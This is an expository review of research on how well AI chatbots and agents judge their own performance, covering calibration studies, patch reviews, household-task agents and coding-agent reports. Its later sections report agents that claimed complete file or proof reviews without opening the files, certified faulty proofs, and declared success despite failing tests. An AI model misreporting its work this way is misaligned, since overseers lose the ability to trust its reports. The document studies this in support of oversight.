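In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Trent Cash's description of a typical person, who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and afterwards says something like 16. That person corrects two thirds of the original error. To do as well, Gemini would have had to lower its estimate to about 4. Cash's figures are an illustration, and the real participants in the drawing game corrected only about a third of their error, reducing their average overestimate from 0.72 sketches to 0.49. The same proportional correction would have brought Gemini's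 estimate down to about 7.

ChatGPT is a fairer comparison with people because it was about as good at the game. Before the game, its predictions were more accurate than people's, with an average error of 1.47 sketches against 2.95. After the game, it raised its estimate by nearly three sketches, and its average error rose to 3.67, clearly worse than people's 2.36.

Both chatbots' confidence ratings for single guesses were much more useful than their estimated totals. When the researchers pooled all the guesses, ChatGPT's AUROC of 0.76 was not significantly different from people's 0.79. When they calculated an AUROC for each participant and averaged the results, people did score higher than ChatGPT, at 0.83 to 0.77. Gemini's 0.74 is less certain because it is based on only about 28 correct guesses in 600. An overseer could have found many of ChatGPT's wrong guesses by sorting them by confidence,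 but would have thought the work much better than it was if they had relied on its estimated total.

### What could the models have learned from answering?

A model can use its earlier answers as evidence only if it still has access to them. The researchers ran every session by hand in the ordinary chat window. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Cash describes a single sequence of instructions, practice, prediction, main task and final estimate. A chatbot normally has the conversation's earlier messages in its context, so the models could presumably see their guesses and their stated confidence in each, though the article doesn't say so explicitly.

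In the main round, a model could see its guesses but got no feedback on whether they were right, nor any signs such as a failed test or an error message. It could only look at the sketches again and add up its own confidence ratings. If those ratings are well calibrated, their sum is the best estimate of how many guesses were right. But a model that misreads a sketch once is likely to misread it again, and if its ratings are too high, the sum will be too.

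People could also draw on how the task had felt. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots lack such cues and that they "do not have the capacity to learn from their own experience".

That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. A model with no evidence about which answers were right should simply repeat its prediction. ChatGPT roughly did this in both quizzes, so we can infer little from its failure to improve there about what it would do with better evidence. But the lack of evidence can't explain why Gemini and ChatGPT raised their estimates so much in the drawing game. Without new evidence, they had no reason to change their estimates, let alone raise them in run after run.

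One possible reason is that the conversation by then contained 20 guesses in the model's own voice. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, models separately rated each of the four options for a multiple-choice question. The ratings should add up to 100%, but they totaled roughly 135% to 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. If a model tends to believe whatever it appears to have said, it will count too many of its own guesses as correct. Nobody has tested this explanation on the drawing game, and it fits Haiku's results badly.

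Gemini also neglected some evidence it had. Before making its prediction, it had learned the correct answers to five practice sketches. It got about 5% of the main sketches right, so if the practice sketches were equally hard, it would have got all five wrong in about four out of five sessions. It still predicted that it would get half of the main sketches right, so feedback might not have fixed its later estimate.

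A chatbot tends to give similar answers each time, so thirty sessions with one chatbot are not equivalent to thirty different people. The small p-values are evidence of how those versions behaved on those questions, not of how chatbots behave in general.

### Newer models, one question at a time

The chatbots in these studies are now several generations old. Cash and colleagues suggest that technical progress had not improved such judgements over their year and a half of testing, but they changed the tasks along with the models, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

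More recent studies mostly have models rate their confidence in single answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easier ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect* and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

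The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the person's age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, compared with a real probability of 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

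The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996 and gave about 80% whatever the question. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had an average slope of 0.168, against 0.732 for the six others. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower, averaging 0.037 against 0.150. LifeEval may overstate how well they adjust in other settings, since its questions make the difficulty plain by stating a margin of error, which coding tasks rarely do.

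ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some asked for precise calculations or spatial reasoning, and others for the exact word at a certain place in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always giving 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

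A model's Brier score depends on how often its answers are right as well as on how well it judges them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored 0.143 if it had given 82.7% confidence on every question. Its actual score of 0.103 is better, so its confidence must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The human score of 0.105 comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, and one person's result is too little evidence to show how people compare.

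Both of these studies collected the model's confidence along with its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence before and after answering. Kale first asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to try. After the model answered the problem, Kale used another prompt to ask for the probability that its answer was correct.

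| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of the changes are improvements, and most are small. The clear exception in size is Sonnet's AUROC in mathematics, which rose from chance level to 0.79. Its AUROC on logic puzzles fell. The AUROC of five smaller open models rose by 0.02 to 0.08 on every type of question, but mostly stayed below 0.7.

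A later paper, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), reports nearly the same figures for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet but describes a different selection of questions, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They disagree on logic, where *Beyond Calibration* puts Sonnet's ECE after answering at 0.47 rather than 0.27, which would mean that answering made its calibration worse. Sonnet's Brier score rises from 0.32 to 0.46, which also suggests this. The later paper also finds that confidence stayed high after a model made up an answer, which is when a warning would be most useful.

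There is less evidence on even newer models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that it had already left out the problems it thought least promising. The study reports no comparable figure for the model's confidence after the attempts.

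### Which parts of the human pattern do models share?

Like people, models tend to be overconfident, especially when the work is hard. This pattern can arise even if models and people judge themselves differently, because any confidence rating that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the pattern in people too. An overseer should therefore expect the most inflated estimates on the tasks where models are most likely to fail.

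Models and people are sometimes overconfident about the same items. In the drawing game, people's overconfidence on each word correlated strongly with ChatGPT's (0.91). In the general quiz, people's overconfidence on each question had almost no relation to any chatbot's. People reviewing a model's work may therefore share its overconfidence on some tasks but not on others.

Unlike people, the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested mostly did not become less confident after a task. This drop in confidence is a crude correction, and it made people's estimates worse in the general quiz, but it usually keeps people from thinking they did well when they did badly. Among the chatbots, only Haiku had this protection. It is unclear whether current models have it, because Kale measured confidence in single answers, not estimates of a total score.

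On single answers, newer models show some of the advantage humans get from judging their performance after answering rather than before. The cause may be different, though. Kale's final prompt includes the question and the answer, labelled as the model's own, so the model can improve on its prediction just by checking whether the answer is correct. Another model given the same text might improve just as much.

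## Can agents tell whether a long task has succeeded?

Agents have some ability to tell whether a long task has succeeded, but they expect success far too often. An agent that has worked for an hour has more evidence than a chatbot that has just answered a question, including error messages, test results and the state it left things in. That evidence helps only if it shows the failure and the model judging the task can see it.

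Two studies asked models to estimate their success before, during and after long tasks, with different results. In the first, from early 2026, models that reviewed finished software patches were no better at spotting failures than models that had seen only the task. In the second, from later that year, newer models estimated their success at simulated household tasks more accurately after the tasks than before, but still overestimated it.

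### Reviewing a finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues, who described the failed authentication fix, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks.

Fresh sessions of the same model estimated the chance of success. One judged before the work began, with the task description and read access to the existing code. Another judged afterwards and also had the finished patch. Neither could run code or tests, or see how the work had gone. A third judged the finished patch under instructions to look for bugs.

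| Model (actual success rate) | When asked | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
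| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate is at least 20 points too high. The models also gave failed attempts high estimates more often than they gave successful attempts low ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Predicting each model's base rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models. The models' best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

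AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, but the differences are well within what chance could produce. Claude's AUROC, for example, was 0.64 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67). Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three moved the same way. But if timing made no difference, three independent changes would all be in the same direction one time in four, and these results aren't independent because the models worked on the same tasks.

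They explain this by saying that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that an agent would have trouble finding the setting's exact internal name. The finished patch failed, although its reviewer had thought the logic seemed sound and had given it an 82% chance of success.

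The published figures also allow the check proposed earlier, which compares the postdictions with predictions shifted to the same average. The Brier score equals the variance of the errors $p_i - y_i$ plus the square of their mean, and that mean is the overconfidence. Shifting every prediction by the same amount changes only the second part:

$$\text{BS}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{BS}_{\text{before}} - o_{\text{before}}^2 + o_{\text{after}}^2$$

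where $o$ is the overconfidence. For GPT this gives 0.33 − 0.35² + 0.39² ≈ 0.36, which is better than the 0.40 of its actual postdictions. The shifted predictions also win for Gemini (0.48 against 0.65) and Claude (0.32 against 0.36). So although Gemini's average estimate fell by 22 points once it saw the patch, much as people's estimates fall after a test, subtracting 22 points from its predictions would have worked better than having it read the patch.

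### Confidence while the work is under way

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the agent had taken a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps. Confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, the last of these below its true success rate of 27%. The reviewer of the finished patch then gave 61%.

This doubt did almost nothing to predict which attempts would fail. Average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so an overseer who stopped the runs with the steepest drops would have stopped slightly too many good ones. Only Gemini's estimates became more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is based on just 22 successes.

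In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked agents to judge their own success. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of software problems. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting its solution, it estimated the chance that the solution worked. The researchers told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task.

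Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, on average, as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

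The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks that they went on to solve, so AUROC rose early in the run. Their confidence on the other tasks then slowly caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting level, which made the last steps before submission a bad time to ask. For several of these models, AUROC rose significantly again when they looked back at what they had submitted. The new wording of the question may partly explain this rise, since it asked whether the agent's edits had worked rather than whether the agent would succeed with its remaining tool calls.

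It is unclear why confidence rose during the work in this experiment and fell in the other. The difference in prompts may explain it, but nobody has tested this. Kaddour and colleagues' prompt told the judge to look for signs of confusion, which are common in half-finished work. An agent asked whether it will eventually succeed can assume that it will fix whatever is still broken.

Learning the results of earlier tasks did not eliminate overconfidence either. Barkan and colleagues also offered each model nine contracts in a row to write a Python function, paying \$1 for working code and charging \$1 for a failure. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each contract it accepted. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts.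 Its estimated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so an overseer who looked only at the estimates would have missed most of what it had learned.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer in the study by Kaddour and colleagues tended to note what was good about a patch and rarely tried to break it. The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to find problems, such as unhandled cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. This cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.12 to 0.13 for all three models. The share of failed patches that still received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. A review with the bug-finding prompt cost \$0.52 instead of \$0.23.

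Any general drop in confidence would have made estimates this high more accurate. The prompt adds information only if it lowers estimates more for bad patches than for good ones.

| Model | Average drop for successful patches | Average drop for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

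For GPT, the prompt only lowered the reviewer's estimates of success, which recalibration does better and with less compute. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have helped the reviewer tell successes from failures, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

One example of the added information comes from a patch to Open Library, a library catalogue that was leaving an identifier out of its search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. An ordinary reviewer considered this a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the field before the user saw it, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch did fail. But in the authentication case, the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimate by only seven percentage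 points.

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates from before and after the work. Using the lower of the two gave a lower ECE than the ordinary review for every model, but a higher one than the bug-finding prompt. Using the higher estimate worsened calibration but gave the highest AUROC in the study for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65). With 100 tasks and several combinations tried, one or two would probably look good by chance.

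Models might also overrate patches because they wrote them. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. The researchers conclude that favouring one's own work cannot explain the overconfidence, because it appears whether a model prefers its own patches or the other model's. But these figures may not show any bias towards one's own work, since both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT's patches did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks. To isolate such a bias, researchers have to show a model the same patch, labelled sometimes as its own and sometimes as another model's.

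### Household tasks with hidden disruptions

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models each control a simulated body in 3D homes and offices. The 100 tasks ranged from waving to jobs with several parts, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. At each turn, the model received an image from its own viewpoint and a written list of the objects in view, and chose one of 42 actions.

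The simulator sometimes disrupted the agent's actions. A door failed to open, a held object fell to the floor, or the agent stopped short of its destination. The agent got no error message, but it could usually see the result in the next image. About half of the runs (49.1%) had no disruption.

Before starting, the agent listed the task requirements it expected to meet. Afterwards, in the same session and with its full history and a final view of the scene, it listed those it thought it had met. Each time, it also stated the probability that its list was exactly right, which can be high even when the agent fails the task. For example, if the agent washed its face but didn't eat the bread as required, a final list that includes the first requirement and omits the second is still correct. ECE and AUROC therefore measure here how well the agent's confidence tracks the accuracy of its list.

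| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, recalibrated | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
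| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

For all eight models, the lists were more accurate after the task than before it. Models began by expecting to complete nearly everything. They lowered their estimates as they worked, but at the end they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. In a task with several requirements, becoming less confident overall could not have produced this improvement, because a correct list has to leave out the right items. When an agent changed its forecast from one step to the next, the new forecast was 36 to 59 percentage points more likely to be right than the old one, depending on the model.

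ECE fell for every model, though only slightly for Terra. AUROC rose for five models and fell for three, with the average rising only from 0.78 to 0.80. Doing the task made the agents' reports more accurate but did little to help them tell which reports to trust.

Yang and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence values with a formula much like Platt scaling, fitted on four fifths of the tasks and tested on the rest. This lowered the ECE of the final judgements from a range of 0.09–0.35 to 0.09–0.14. Recalibrating the forecasts worked just as well, and for six of the eight models the recalibrated forecasts had a lower ECE than the recalibrated final judgements. The main reason to wait until the end is therefore that the final judgements are more accurate, not that they are better calibrated.

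After each action, the agents also judged whether the action had led to progress, no change, or a setback. Recalibration cut the ECE of Gemini's confidence in these judgements from 0.20 to 0.0003, but only by making its confidence nearly the same for every judgement, like Reporter A's.

### How agents come to think they have made progress

These judgements of single actions show where the overestimates come from. All eight models recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and often missed setbacks, where a requirement they had already met no longer held.

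GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the false reports of progress by cause. About 70% of those from GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek involved the wrong object. One agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and was 96% confident that it had made progress. Just over half of those from GPT-6.1 Terra involved the right object but an unmet condition, such as sitting down before closing the door when the task required the reverse. Agents also counted preparation as progress, for example opening a cupboard that turned out to be empty, and some counted the same achievement twice.

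Agents missed setbacks when they reasoned from what they had intended to do. One agent dropped its bread because of a disruption, noticed that its hand was empty, and concluded that it had finished eating, although the bread was in view on the floor. DeepSeek correctly reported progress after picking up a mop. When the mop fell, it noted that it had failed to clean the stain but reported no change. It gave 99% confidence both times.

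Errors about single steps then affected the forecast for the whole task. If an agent kept the same forecast after a false report of progress, its confidence rose, though by less than after a true one. If it changed its forecast after a false report, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by about 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. The agents also judged their current progress less accurately as a run went on. Early in a task, reporting no progress is usually right because almost nothing has been done. By the late stage, the agents were overestimating their progress by 11 to 22 points.

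### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ in too many ways for their results to show what makes judgement after the task useful. The household agents judged their own work with the full history, and they could see much of the result, such as a dropped mop on the floor. The patch reviewers saw neither the history nor any test results, and a faulty patch can look just like a working one. The household agents had to describe the outcome, while the reviewers had to predict whether a patch would pass tests they couldn't see. The household models are also newer.

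*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on one of these differences. Four models each stated their confidence at the end of a run, then judged the run again in a separate call after reading its complete record. The tasks came from ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), AppWorld (errands in simulated apps) and SWE-bench Verified.

| Tasks | AUROC at the end of the run, range | AUROC after re-reading, range |
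|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| AppWorld | 0.58 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.83 |

The fresh reader had a higher AUROC in eight of the twelve comparisons and a lower one in three, and the average difference was only 0.01. A fresh context therefore seems to do little harm as long as the reader has the record. The missing record, or the nature of the tasks, is more likely to have hurt the patch reviewers' performance than the new session itself.

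How easy it is to judge success depends heavily on the type of task. Zhang and colleagues left two further sets of tasks out of their main comparison because failure was so obvious in the record that every method did well. In AppWorld, by contrast, a failed run often shows no obvious errors. In one example, an agent orders groceries and every call to the shop's software reports success. The agent is 90% confident that it has succeeded, but it has left out the delivery slot, so the order defaults to today.

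The missing record can't fully explain the AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, though. In the software tasks, Zhang and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single call, so their records also contained no test results, yet AUROC was 0.70 to 0.83. SWE-bench Verified contains both easy and very hard problems, while SWE-bench Pro consists of substantial ones, and a judge can do well on a mixed set just by noticing which problems are hard.

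### Recognizing a hard task and recognizing a failed attempt

This possibility affects how to read every AUROC above. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that an agent's confidence can rank successes above failures because some tasks are easier, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. An overseer who already knows which tasks are hard needs the agent to tell a good attempt from a bad one. To measure that, researchers must run the same task several times and compare only those attempts, ideally at the same step.

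Hathidara tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three simulated environments. The model's stated confidence was close to useless as a guide to whether a run would succeed, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. When Hathidara trained the model on the outcomes of its runs, it learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task.

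Neither the patch study nor the household study separates these abilities. The household tasks ranged from nodding to multi-part jobs, and the models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before they started, so much of their later ability to tell success from failure may also come from knowing which tasks are hard. Zhang and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing only tasks on which the other three models had the same success rate. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74. However, this is an average over nine sets of tasks, only three of which involve agents.

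### What running tests adds

Unlike the patch reviewers, most coding agents can run code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's own checks can be trusted. Ten agents attempted 89 tasks by typing commands into a terminal. For each run, other language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded what the agent concluded from its later checks. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the official tests.

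The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't ask them to.

| | Average of ten agents | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution was correct | 32% | 12% | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong solutions that the agent's checks caught | 61% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Solution was correct when the checks found an error | 7% | 1% | 13% | 15% |
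| Solution was correct when the checks found none | 52% | 30% | 64% | 67% |
| Final solution was correct | 57% | 27% | 79% | 78% |

Checks that found an error were nearly always right, but finding no error was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct. For GPT-5.5, finding no error raised the chance that the solution was correct from 49% to only 64%. The stronger models caught a smaller share of their mistakes than the weakest one did, probably because the mistakes they still make are harder to notice.

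These figures suggest why asking an agent at the very end whether it succeeded is less useful than one might expect. GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors its checks caught. By the time it stops, it has fixed most of the failures it can see, and many of those that remain are ones its checks missed. That leaves it with less evidence for judging the result.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found the same weakness in current models on longer work. They gave nine models 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps. Agents had two to four hours for each step, and later steps built on their own earlier code. Overall, 65% of the steps failed. When an agent reported a step complete and mentioned no shortcoming, the step had still failed 57% of the time.

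A clean report of completion works like the higher of two confidence levels. Agents gave one after 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed, for an AUROC of $(1 + 0.73 - 0.52)/2$, or about 0.6.

Models vary widely around that average. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without reservation. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 86% and 82%, so its reports gave almost no information about whether a step had succeeded. The difference is largely in how often the agent admits to problems. Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

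The time a step took would not have helped these agents judge their success, though people use time as a clue to how well they have done. When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing runs lasted about equally long. The agents stopped because they thought they had finished, not because they were short of time. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

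The agents often checked their work only against their own idea of what it should do. A test an agent writes for its own code repeats any misunderstanding in that code. An agent running Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although the official specification was in its workspace. Agents in successful runs were more likely to compare the result with something independent, such as the original program or a standard test suite.

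Some agents stopped even though they had evidence that they had failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests to coding agents. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own output named a test that also failed in the final grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. In these cases, an overseer could learn more by searching the record for failed tests than by asking the agent how it had done.

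In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, those that ended with a passing test succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those that ended with a failing test. The agents' tests therefore mostly indicated which stages were hard, and were almost no help in telling which attempts at a stage had succeeded.

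The outcome of the previous stage was far more informative. Of the stages that passed the agent's own tests, 71% were correct when the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5% were correct when it had failed them. The rate was lower after a failure because agents rarely noticed their earlier mistakes and kept building on them.

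## Do agents report accurately what they did?

Agents often overstate what they did, even when their own records contain the correct account. In a test of 1,140 file reviews, published in September 2026, agents left at least one file unopened about two thirds of the time. In four out of five of those cases, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. In real coding sessions, more than a third of work reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

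An agent only has to look back at its own session to report which files it read or which commands it ran. Estimating whether a patch works is harder because the agent may have to guess at facts it doesn't have, such as the results of hidden tests.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information about the state of the work reaches the user. They asked agents 4,799 questions about it across 37 coding tasks, and the agents could answer 93.6%. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7%, but readers with only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. Adding everything the terminal had displayed raised this to 73.6%. When readers couldn't answer, the agent had most often mentioned the matter but left out the details they needed.

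### Reviews of files the agents never opened

OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues, covers both false claims and omissions. It has five review tasks: auditing a billing service's security, checking how a company's cloud infrastructure is configured, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files. Eight commercial models worked in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models (which anyone can download) worked in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code.

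The agents had instructions to explain how they had scoped their review, and nothing in the prompts pressured them to mislead anyone. Every collection fits in the context window of each commercial model, so lack of room can't explain why those models skipped files.

To measure which files an agent had opened, the researchers identified the lines unique to each file. A file counted as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool call's output, even if the file had several hundred lines. Seeing only the file's name in a list did not count. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report on an incomplete review with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

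The researchers also planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The last column shows how often the agents failed to report them.

| Review and report | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file opened | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Files unopened, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Files unopened, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
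| Files unopened, complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the reviews, 67.9% were incomplete, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading: they contained a false claim or did not mention the gap. Every model's reports were misleading for more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A developer's more capable models were no more honest about gaps than its less capable ones.

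The models misled in different ways. When Opus 5 skipped files, it either admitted this or falsely claimed a full review. Grok 4.6 didn't mention the skipped files in 66% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in 10%. GPT-5.6-terra stated in one report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the agent's context.

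The most extreme false claim came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. On the same task, a run of Opus 5 gave the kind of account an overseer needs. It listed how many proofs it had read line by line in each folder and named the largest unread group as the main gap in its report.

Skipping files isn't always a mistake. Someone planning two weeks of work can reasonably search a backlog for urgent items without reading all of it. But users can't tell whether they received a full or partial review. At most 37% of the reports that mentioned no gaps came from reviews in which the agent had opened every file.

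The judge assessed the same reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, and the 80.4% figure would have changed by less than a percentage point. Random variation in the verdicts therefore doesn't explain the figure, although the judge could still be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report had made a false claim or only left out the gap, and both count as misleading.

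### What the unopened files concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These figures pool five tasks of varying difficulty, so part of the difference may come from which tasks the agents left unfinished. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, probably in large part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to notice.

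Comparing what agents read with what they found gives more direct evidence. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it still read less than half of the lines. Some agents also read a defect without noticing it. When a model was given a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. Comparing the report with the list of opened files can't catch this false assurance, because the agent did read the file.

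The researchers also tested whether splitting up the reading would help. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the tasks and had to either use subagents (helper sessions that do part of the work) or do everything themselves. Each condition had 600 runs.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
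| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, total | 276 | 183 |

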